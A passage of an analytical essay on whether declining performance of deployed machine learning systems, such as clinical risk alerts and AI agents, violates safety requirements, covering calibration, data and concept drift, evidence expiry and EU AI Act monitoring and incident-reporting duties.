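# Loss of Trustworthiness in Deployed Machine Learning Systems as a Safety Requirement Violation

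## Background: trust, safety requirements and drift

A machine learning system derives its behaviour from patterns in past data instead of rules written by a programmer. Before release, its developers measure its performance on data they held back from training. The result applies to the period and setting that data came from. Patients, roads, fraudsters and hospital computers change afterwards, so the system's performance can decline even if its code stays the same. Where people use the system for decisions that can hurt someone, this decline may violate a condition of its release.

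*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. One of them estimates each ward patient's chance of being transferred to intensive care within 24 hours and lists those above a threshold for the ward team to review. It met its acceptance criteria before deployment, and nobody altered the model, its input definitions or the threshold during the study. Within the first six months, its estimates had begun to diverge from the actual rate of transfers, though it still ranked patients by risk almost as well as before. The ranking later worsened too. Such a failure raises no error message, because the program still reads its inputs and returns a number.

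### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

Whether the ward team trusted the alert is a separate question from whether the alert deserved their trust. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) describes trust as a person's attitude towards a system, and trustworthiness as the property of the system that would justify that attitude. Either can occur without the other. A person's expertise and personality also predict how much they trust an AI system, so trust is a poor measure of how well the system works.

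*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust more exactly, in terms of a contract, which is an explicit commitment about one capability, such as keeping accuracy above 90%. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. A person trusts the model to that contract if they believe it can do so and accept the risk of relying on it. Such trust is warranted only when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether tampering with the model's ability to keep the contract could change the person's trust. The model on the ward did lose some of this ability, so a doctor who kept reading its percentages as before would seem to hold unwarranted trust, even if that trust looked sensible at the start.

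A system usually has several contracts. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls the full set a "trustworthiness profile". The profile varies by context because some uses require more accuracy or fairness than others.

Reliability is narrower than trustworthiness. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the term in the engineering sense of continued correct operation, over time and under expected conditions. Trustworthiness includes reliability along with properties such as transparency, privacy, accountability and human oversight. Because reliability is limited to expected conditions, an engineer might fairly call the ward alert reliable under the conditions of its validation, but that doesn't assure correct operation on a ward where those conditions no longer hold.

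### What makes a requirement a safety requirement

A safety requirement is a stated condition that a system must meet to keep the risk of harm acceptable. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers derive one. They start with the hazards of the whole system, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and work out how the machine learning component could contribute to them. The first version of the requirement does not mention machine learning. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. Engineers then translate this into quantities they can measure on a model. The box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the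 person. The component must also detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, across a stated range of lighting and regardless of their pose.

A performance target may use the same 0.93 figure without linking it to a hazard. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, misreading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70, but each counts as one error in plain accuracy. Two sign readers with equal accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how dangerous they are.

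The two kinds of measure can also move in opposite directions. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked on an experimental program that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving no drug and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure, and retrained the program with penalties for them. Across 984,269 decision points in hospital records, the retrained program recommended hazardous decisions 18,929 times, down from 20,079, but its estimated overall score fell from 99.5 to 90. Some fall was to be expected because the new penalties count against the score, but anyone monitoring only that score would have concluded that the program had become worse.

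Engineers gather requirements and evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A requirement is violated whenever the condition it specifies is false, whether or not anyone has noticed.

### AUROC, calibration and labels

Checking whether such a condition still holds usually requires comparing the system's outputs with labels, which are the actual outcomes or correct answers. For the ward alert, the label records whether the patient went to intensive care within 24 hours.

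AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks cases. For the ward alert, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who went to intensive care had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The alert's AUROC was 0.82 at validation, so it ranked about 82 out of 100 such pairs correctly. Its AUROC was 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that.

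AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 40%, would not change it. Doubling would worsen calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among 100 patients with a score of 10%, about 10 should have the event. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain how to interpret two numbers that summarise calibration, the slope and the intercept. The slope is ideally 1, and a lower value suggests that the estimates are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. *Perioperative risk scores* illustrates this with a model that predicts a risk near 100% for a group in which 75% have the event, and near 0% for a group in which 25% do. The intercept is ideally 0, and a negative value suggests that the model overestimates risk on average.

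The ward alert's calibration slope fell from 1.01 at validation to 0.88 and then 0.71, and its intercept fell from 0.02 to −0.18 and then −0.36. Its AUROC changed much less, falling one point in the first six months and four in total.

Calibration matters because staff act when a predicted risk crosses a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues compare two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on two million patients in the United Kingdom. At a treatment threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated formula, with an AUROC of 0.771, selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. The other has a slightly better AUROC of 0.776 but overstates risk and selects 206. The differences can be smaller when a single model is applied to later patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model built on data from 2008–2010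 and applied to intensive-care patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, at an alarm threshold of 10%, it missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raised seven more false alarms than it had in 2008–2010.

All of these measures need labels, which arrive some time after the outputs they describe. This delay is called the label lag. In Kopanitsa's study it was 24 to 72 hours for the ward alert, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis alert and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic tool in outpatient clinics. The diagnostic tool produced about 96,000 outputs over 18 to 24 months, or roughly 130 to 175 a day. At a lag of eight weeks, about 7,000 to 10,000 outputs would be in use at any time before anyone could tell whether they were right. Telemetry, meaning operating signals such as missing inputs and delays, has no such lag.

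### Data drift, prevalence and concept drift

Here x stands for a system's inputs (temperature, pulse, laboratory values) and y for the outcome (sepsis or no sepsis). P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome for a patient with those inputs. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define drift in the broad sense as a change in the joint distribution P(x, y) between two points in time. Since P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x), drift means that P(y | x), P(x) or both have changed.

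Data drift is a change in the input distribution, P(x). Khan and Sadaoui also call it virtual drift and give the example of a weather model that was trained on autumn data and now receives winter data. The relation between readings and weather stays the same, but the model was trained on few readings like these and may perform poorly on them.

P(y) changes when the outcome becomes more or less common. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a set of models that predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. Between 2003 and 2012, the incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, with AUROCs near 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk.

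Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same inputs become associated with different outcomes. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020 because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

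A hypothetical hospital ward shows how P(x), P(y) and P(y | x) are related. Half the patients have a fever, and 20% of those have sepsis, compared with 4% of the rest. The prevalence P(y) is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%. Suppose the share of patients with a fever rises to 80%. Prevalence rises to 16.8%, but the risks of 20% and 4% are unchanged, so a model that learned them is still correct. Suppose instead that the share stays at half, but a new virus causes many of the fevers and the risk of sepsis among patients with a fever drops to 8%. Prevalence falls to 6%, and the model's estimate of 20% is two and a half times too high. P(y) changed in both cases, so a change in prevalence alone does not show whether a model has become inaccurate. A change in P(y | x) would, but detecting one typically requires labelled data, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*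 (2026) points out.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift, in which only the baseline risk changes, from structural drift, in which the weight of each predictor changes. Re-estimating one number corrects level drift, while structural drift calls for a new model. In the registry, the fitted model showed only level drift, even though 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between eras. The changes in these associations apparently partly cancelled out.

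### Decline without a change in the world

The data a model receives about patients can change even when the patients do not. In Kopanitsa's study, the ward alert and the sepsis alert increasingly ran without recent vital signs, with laboratory results still pending and documentation unfinished. These gaps were associated with worse calibration, although the study cannot show that they caused it. A broken data pipeline changes P(x) just as a change in the patients would, but it should be fixed by repairing the feed, not by retraining the model on the faulty data.

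Software updates are a second source. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a hospital's record system can change the internal definition of a variable, so that the model receives the same field with a different meaning. The provider may also change the AI system itself. Ferrario and Hatherley list retraining, recalibration, new software dependencies and redesigned interfaces, any of which can change an output or how a user should interpret it. They are particularly concerned about users who have learned over months how a system behaves and are not told that its behavior has changed.

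AI agents, in which a language model carries out tasks over many sessions, also accumulate memory. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that such an agent can decline even when its model is frozen, because the harness around the model (its prompts, memory, tools and settings) keeps changing. Summaries omit details, similar entries make the relevant one harder to retrieve, and the agent keeps using facts that have since been corrected. For example, an assistant may go on enforcing a dietary restriction that the user has lifted. Maintenance, such as switching to a new model to manage the memory, can also remove information the agent had kept.

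A model's performance can also worsen when its use changes. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136, after the hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader population. Within the original population, the number was still only 22.

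A useful model can even appear less accurate because people act on its predictions. If staff respond to a high score and prevent the event, the case is labelled as a non-event, and the predicted risk appears too high. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) call this problem particularly difficult, since nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention.

### Gradual, sudden and recurring decline

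Gradual decline is the easiest to overlook. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe how EuroSCORE, a formula for predicting the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so its predictions had gone from about a third too high to nearly three times the actual rate. Its AUROC did not fall systematically. Two kinds of drift probably contributed, as patients became older, which raised the predictions, while better surgery and aftercare reduced deaths. Some researchers, including Khan and Sadaoui, distinguish gradual drift, in which old and new patterns coexist for a time, from incremental drift, in which one pattern slowly turns into another.

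*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports a sudden rise in alerts from the same sepsis model that Michigan switched off. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. The alert counts do not show how much of the change was concept drift and how much was data drift.

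Recurring decline comes and goes with a cycle. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud that spikes every year around Black Friday, and influenza affects hospital models similarly. A team that retrains on the latest few weeks may fit its model to a pattern that is about to end. Finlayson and colleagues suggest retraining the model to account for the season or using different models at different times of year.

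## Conceptual accounts: when declining trustworthiness breaks a requirement

Whether a decline in trustworthiness breaks a requirement depends on what was promised and how precisely it was written down. If the hospital in Kopanitsa's study had promised an AUROC of at least 0.80 for its ward alert, the alert would have met that requirement for six months and missed it afterwards, when its AUROC was 0.78. It would have missed a promised calibration slope of at least 0.90 within the first six months, when the slope was 0.88. If the hospital had promised only "an accurate alert", nobody could say when the alert stopped meeting the requirement.

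### Trustworthiness as a function of time

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who discusses trust in a model must state which contract they mean. They favour the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. They also hold that each contract applies only in a particular context. A model that classifies medical samples can do well on samples like its training data and badly on samples with rarer features, so a contract for accuracy on common samples does not cover rare ones.

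Developers usually test a model on data to show that it can fulfil a contract. Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions behind such a test: the data represent the cases that matter, the process that generates those cases hardly changes over time, and the metric measures what the contract requires. Drift violates the second assumption. But their definition of a trustworthy model does not specify a time, so a user has to reapply it at each moment.

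Ferrario adds the date in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, where τ(t) stands for a system's level of trustworthiness at time t. It is a number computed from the levels of all the capabilities that the system's contracts cover. The paper's toy example has a single contract, to keep accuracy above 90%:

- τ(t) = 1 if accuracy is at least 0.9
- τ(t) = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 0.7 but below 0.9
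- τ(t) = 0 if accuracy is below 0.7

Suppose that a team checks such a system five times and retrains it before the last check.

| Check | Accuracy | τ | Accuracy minus 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 1 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.5 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| 5, after retraining | 0.92 | 1 | +0.02 |

Accuracy falls three points at check 2 and another three at check 3, but τ changes only at check 3. The steps in τ can distort a decline far more than this. A fall from 0.901 to 0.899 adds two errors per 1,000 cases and halves τ, while a fall from 0.89 to 0.71 adds 180 errors per 1,000 and leaves τ at 0.5.

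Ferrario suggests defining τ so that small variations do not affect it. This works in the middle of a band, but near the edge a small variation can still change τ. A stepped τ does suit the paper's purpose of deciding when a changed AI system still counts as the same system, because Ferrario's criterion requires τ to be equal at both dates. If τ were smooth, every fluctuation would make the system a different one.

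Someone monitoring safety also needs to know how far accuracy fell. A smooth score, such as accuracy divided by 0.9 and capped at 1, would drop from 1 to 0.999 with the two extra errors and from 0.989 to 0.789 with the 180. But the score would not jump when accuracy crosses 90%, so a monitor has to record both whether the condition holds and by how much it holds or fails.

### Risk limits and margins

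Engineers can write a safety requirement as a condition, R(t) ≤ ε, that must hold throughout operation. Here R(t) is the rate of unsafe events in a recent window of operation ending at time t, and ε is the highest acceptable rate. The system violates the requirement when the margin, ε − R(t), is negative. Estimating R(t) from scarce, delayed labels is a separate statistical problem.

A shrinking margin is a decline but not yet a violation. If the limit is 20 unsafe events per 1,000 and the rate climbs from 5 to 15, the margin falls from 15 to 5 and the requirement still holds. A system can also violate the requirement without declining, for example if it has run at 25 per 1,000 since its first day.

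Whether an agent breaks the requirement depends on how many of its recent actions are counted. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers relevant to the validation of AI agents and defines an "unsafe-action rate", the share of an agent's recent actions or recommendations that break its safety constraints. In a constructed example, an agent advises on setting up an industrial motor drive, and 2 of its last 25 recommendations are unsafe, a rate of 0.08 against an illustrative limit of 0.02.

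They suggest windows of 10 to 100 steps. If the 75 recommendations before those 25 were all safe, the rate over a window of 100 is exactly 0.02, and the requirement holds. In a window of 25, a single unsafe recommendation gives a rate of 0.04, so the limit of 0.02 allows none. Longer windows dilute a burst of failures, and old failures also stay in the count longer after a repair.

For these reasons, Mirto and colleagues would not use the rate alone to decide whether to stop an action. They would immediately block any action that breaks a hard constraint, whatever the rate, and use a high rate to trigger escalation and new tests. They also want a separate count of the most severe events, preferably with zero tolerance, because one catastrophic action barely changes an unweighted rate.

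Averages over groups can also hide a violation. Suppose a hospital limits missed emergencies to 2% of patients. Nine in ten patients face a risk of 1%, and the rest face 6%. The average is 1.5%, so the requirement holds, but it would fail if the limit applied to each group separately. If the high-risk group grows to a quarter of all patients, the average rises to 2.25% and breaks the limit, even though nobody's own risk has changed.

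The same thing can happen when a monitor averages over several requirements. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a "viability index" for AI agents, a weighted average of the distances to three limits, on safety (weight 0.5), fairness (0.3) and stability (0.2). Each distance is at most 1, reaches 0 at the limit and is negative beyond it. With distances of −0.2 for safety, 0.8 for fairness and 0.9 for stability, the index is −0.10 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.32, a positive value that suggests the agent is within its limits even though it has broken the safety limit.

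Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge this and also classify the agent by its worst single constraint, but their forecast still relies on the average. It fits a line to the last 50 values of the index and extends the line to zero to estimate how much time the agent has left. They call the estimate conservative because the index cannot reach zero before some constraint has failed. For the same reason, the forecast tends to overstate the time left before the first violation, which is more dangerous than understating it.

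### When the evidence expires first

A system can still meet a requirement after the evidence for this no longer applies. If a hospital replaces its record system, the ward alert may work as well as before, but its acceptance test was run on a set-up that no longer exists. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) makes the general point that confidence in a system can fall because the evidence has aged, even if the system has not degraded. Evidence may age faster for an AI agent in a shifting market than for a simple classifier in a stable setting.

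Mirto and colleagues conclude that a safety argument for an AI agent needs explicit evidence-expiry conditions. These specify which changes invalidate earlier claims, which signals are sufficient warning, and how much the operator must then retest. Without them, an operator can see that something has changed but has no rule for deciding when the system is no longer validated. Only 14 of the 262 papers were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time.

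Another of their constructed examples, an agent that supports nurses after operations, shows that a system can still meet a requirement after the evidence for it has expired. The agent's advice on medication must use data no more than 60 minutes old. The agent retrieves a kidney test that is 105 minutes old, and a monitor blocks the advice until someone refreshes the data, so the requirement holds. The evidence that the agent always meets this requirement expires separately, when its tools' data format or the 60-minute policy changes. After a format change, the agent may still be using fresh data, but the earlier tests no longer show that it does.

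*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) turns expiry into a rule that software can check. A test result is valid at time t only if:

- the test passed, and an authorised party signed the record
- no more than a set maximum age has gone by since the test ran
- the test's own specification and the context of use still match the record
- every declared dependency, such as a data file, still has the digital fingerprint noted at the time.

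The word "declared" is the weak point, because the ward alert's calibration worsened without any change to the model or its settings. A rule that checked only for such changes would still have treated the acceptance test as valid, and only the age limit could have prevented that.

However, no single age limit suits every system. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines software that adjusts itself while running and has a language model approve each adjustment. When the researchers re-examined approvals after a delay of eight steps in five test environments, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts had changed, depending on the environment. They recommend pairing every approval with a rule for whether it is still valid when it is used, and a fallback for when it is not. Mirto and colleagues also point out that recent data can be wrong and old data can still be right.

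*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for authorising AI systems that would attach an expiry date, a fixed configuration and a list of dependencies to each piece of evidence. A change would then cancel only the evidence that depended on what changed, so operators would not have to retest everything each time. Under this method, an unresolved question never counts as safe. Nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

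Retraining restores performance, but it produces a new model, and evidence that the old model met the requirement does not carry over to it. This applies at check 5 in the table above, even though τ is back at 1. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, treat a retrained model as a copy of the original and define four grades of trustworthy copy, according to how many of the original's outputs it preserves and how closely. They also cite earlier work on inexact copies of programs, which found that a copy inherits the original's violations of a safety property but does not necessarily inherit its compliance. After concept drift, the new model should not closely resemble the old one, because a faithful copy would repeat answers that have become wrong.

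Sometimes the operator cannot tell that the evidence is out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines fairness audits of language models that run on a provider's servers. No contract in the study guaranteed a stable model or a notice period, and no document required the provider to tell the auditor about a change. Some providers stated notice periods, but in both cases that the researchers could check, the provider had not kept to them. An organisation that relies on such a provider may therefore hold an audit of a model it no longer uses.

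### Is lost trustworthiness itself a violation?

On the contract view, a fall in accuracy to 88% seems to violate the requirement even if no one is harmed, because the commitment was to keep accuracy above 90%.

Safety engineers have a similar notion, the safety contract. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes it as a set of guarantees that a component must fulfil whenever its inputs satisfy certain assumptions, so that the whole system can meet its safety goals. Hawkins and colleagues ask for evidence that the component's safety requirements continue to hold during operation. The review *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) observes that the requirements in their method always concern the model's performance and robustness. A pedestrian detector that must score 0.93 and falls to 0.91 would then violate a safety requirement even if every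 car still stops in time.

Other safety researchers object that safety is a property of whole systems. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that techniques for improving a model may make it more reliable but cannot on their own support a claim that it is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that many accidents happen while every part works as intended. On this view, a component's decline is at most one possible cause of harm.

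Briand (2022), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, treats failure as a property of the whole system that depends on the model's errors and on countermeasures such as safety monitors. One example is a network that locates points on a driver's face, which a car can use to detect drowsiness. His team generated test images on which the network badly misplaced more than 93% of the points on average. Briand does not count all of these errors as failures, and notes that the software may be able to use other points for the same purpose.

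Srivastava uses a formula that makes this objection precise. The expected loss from a given kind of failure is P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F], where F is the failure, H is harm that occurs despite the safeguards, and S is the severity of that harm. A worse model raises P(F), while safeguards act mainly on P(H | F).

In a hypothetical braking system with severity held constant, the detector is allowed to miss at most 7% of pedestrians, in line with the figure of 0.93. A second sensor catches most of the pedestrians the detector misses, and the car as a whole is allowed to fail to brake for at most 1% of pedestrians.

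| Situation | Detector misses | Second sensor misses those too | Car fails to brake | Detector's limit (7%) | Car's limit (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 7% | 10% | 0.7% | Met | Met |
| Detector declines | 9% | 10% | 0.9% | Broken | Met |
| Detector declines further | 11% | 10% | 1.1% | Broken | Broken |
| Second sensor declines | 7% | 20% | 1.4% | Met | Broken |

When the detector misses 9% of pedestrians, the second sensor catches enough of them to keep the car within its limit. The car becomes unsafe if only the second sensor declines, even though the detector still meets its contract.

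A defender of the contract view can reply that the car's margin has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.1 percentage points by the time the detector misses 9%. Engineers set the detector's limit so that the safeguards would not have to handle more than their share of the errors, and an operator who waits until the car breaches its own limit has lost that protection. The claim that a safeguard will handle the errors also needs evidence. Hawkins and colleagues require a demonstration that the system monitors erroneous behaviour sufficiently and responds to it acceptably. Srivastava would credit a safeguard only after it has worked under realistic failures, and warns of approval steps that reviewers treat as a formality.

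The system side can reasonably answer that many contracts have nothing to do with a hazard. One of Ferrario's examples is a promise of 99.9% uptime over any 30 days, with no interruption longer than ten minutes. Breaking that promise makes a system less trustworthy, but a film recommender that breaks it endangers nobody. Festor and colleagues' sepsis program even recommended fewer hazardous decisions after its overall score had fallen.

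Contracts that rest on assumptions also stop applying when operating conditions drift outside those assumptions. If a detector's guarantee covers only a stated range of lighting, the detector can miss most pedestrians on a darker road without breaking its contract. Hawkins and colleagues address this at the system level by requiring the safety argument to cover assumptions that may become invalid during operation.

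The claim that lost trustworthiness is itself a violation is therefore too broad, but it holds in some cases. Dobbe holds that engineers can express safety goals only for the system as a whole and must then translate them into requirements on the model. Once they have set a particular limit for the model, crossing it violates a safety requirement, even if the system is still within its own limit. Briand also takes this approach, deriving 27 requirements for the face-tracking network, one for each point. A decline that crosses no such limit is a warning rather than a violation. An operator could also promise outright that a system will "remain trustworthy", and any loss would then break that promise. Whether an operator has done so depends on the wording of the standards, laws and agreements that bind it.

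### Agent senescence

Marín and Chaudhary picture an AI agent's behaviour as a point inside a region where the agent meets all its constraints. The agent shows "senescence", their term for decline, over a period if its distance to the edge of that region never grows.

The paper names four causes of declining trustworthiness: an agent's behaviour drifts after updates or changes in its inputs, attackers learn where its limits lie, its settings go out of date, and bias builds up. Bias can reinforce itself. A monitor with little data on a group of people applies stricter thresholds to them and blocks more of their requests, then counts the blocks as further anomalies and keeps the thresholds strict. The paper supports the framework with theory and worked examples and leaves quantitative tests to later work.

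The definition is a poor fit for the idea of ageing. It is too broad because a constant distance is also non-increasing, so an unchanging system in an unchanging world counts as senescent however far it is from the edge. It is also too strict, because a single small rise disqualifies a whole period. An agent whose accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.91, rose to 0.915 and then fell to 0.89 would not count as senescent over that period, although it ended below a limit of 0.9.

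It also fails once the agent has crossed the edge, since an ordinary distance is never negative. If the edge is the limit of 0.9, the first four checks in the table of accuracies are 0.04, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 away from it. The distance grows from check 2 onwards while the system gets worse, so the system no longer counts as senescent just as it breaks its contract. Signed distances, which Marín and Chaudhary already use for the individual constraints, would fix this by giving +0.04, +0.01, −0.02 and −0.04.

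The distance to a limit can also shrink because the limit itself changes. Their framework includes an automatic controller that may tighten an agent's limits but never loosen them. It measures the distance to the drift limit as (limit − measured drift) / limit. With a measured drift of 0.06 and a limit of 0.10, the distance is 0.4. If the controller tightens the limit to 0.08, the distance falls to 0.25 even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The margin ε − R(t) also shrinks whenever someone lowers ε.

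A better definition would use signed distances, hold the limits fixed and require a net fall larger than the measurement error. Senescence and violation would still be separate, because an agent can age for years without reaching a limit, and a single provider update can make a stable agent cross one.

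## Standards and laws: what must stay true after deployment

Laws and standards usually let the developer choose a performance measure and a required level, then impose duties when the system falls below that level, causes harm, or is changed. They seldom require more broadly that the system remain trustworthy, so it can decline slowly without triggering any of these duties.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets its strictest continuing duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I lists older product-safety laws, including the one for medical devices, and AI in products covered by those laws can also count as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer is the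 organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must also state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

The Act sets no number for "appropriate", so the obvious level to check a system against is the one its provider chooses to declare. A provider could declare an AUROC and leave out calibration, the measure on which the ward alert declined most.

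It is also unclear whether Article 15 covers a system's performance after deployment or only its design. On a narrow reading, a provider that built its system carefully has complied, even if a pandemic later ruins the system's accuracy. The verbs in the duty, "designed and developed", support this reading. On a broad reading, the system must keep performing, since "throughout their lifecycle" would otherwise add little.

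The European Commission's *Article 72*, as amended in July 2026, favours the broad reading. It requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can "evaluate the continuous compliance" of the system with the high-risk requirements, which include Article 15. Providers would have little to evaluate if they could settle compliance at release.

Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider with reason to think that its system no longer conforms must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. On the broad reading, a gradual decline can therefore create a duty to act before anyone is hurt. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

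Article 72 requires providers to monitor each system in proportion to the technology and its risks, under a written plan, but it does not specify how often to measure performance or how large a drop matters. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by September 2, 2027. Spain's AI regulator has already issued its own guide. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*, the guide recommends continuous indicators with automated alerts, plus regular accuracy tests, and lists ageing training data as one cause of performance problems.

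### When a decline becomes a reportable incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

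The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a system as malfunctioning if it "fails to uphold the performance stated by the provider in the technical documentation", and gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example. But Article 73 requires providers to report only malfunctions that lead to serious harm, so a provider that finds a ten-point fall in accuracy before it has caused such harm does not have to report the malfunction.

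The provider must report harm within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests across several member states. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for drift because retraining is the natural response to a declining model, and overwriting the old model or its data may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

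Gradual decline fits poorly with the draft's test of causation, under which a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. Suppose a triage system missed 20 of every 100 emergencies at release and now misses 25, made up of 20 it would have missed anyway and five it misses because of the decline. For any one of the 25 patients, the chance that the original system would have caught the emergency is 5 in 25, or 20%, so nobody can show that the decline probably caused that patient's harm.

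The provider could instead report each miss as a misclassification, because the Commission also lists misclassifications, such as a system wrongly rating a patient as low risk. The authority would then receive reports of individual errors, and it would need to know how many emergencies the system had handled to see that the error rate had risen.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) raises the related objection that the draft misses harm that accumulates over many events, because it assumes one system, one occurrence and a simple line of causation. The paper's examples concern interactions between AI systems, such as pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that pushed prices up by reacting to each other. A slowly declining model also causes small harms that add up, even when it works alone.

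The rules differ for AI that is itself a medical device or a safety component of one. Its providers report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the AI Act, and harm to health falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That regulation's definition of an incident includes "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device. Its Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. They must compare the increase with the frequency they stated in advance. Because this duty concerns a trend across many cases, it does not require proof that a decline in performance harmed a particular patient.

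### Application dates and systems already in use

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed much of this. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and the duties in Articles 20 and 26 apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and the late appointment of the national bodies that carry out assessments.

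The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. The duties to monitor and report therefore formally apply before most of the rules that classify a system as high-risk and most of the requirements a provider would check it against.

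Older systems may stay outside the Act for much longer. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally applies only if the system later undergoes "significant changes in [its] design". Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool in 2026 and the job market then changes until the tool ranks candidates badly. The decline does not bring the tool under the Act, because the design has not changed, but redesigning the model to restore its accuracy may. A provider that wants to avoid the new duties therefore has a reason to leave a declining model alone. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

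### US medical devices

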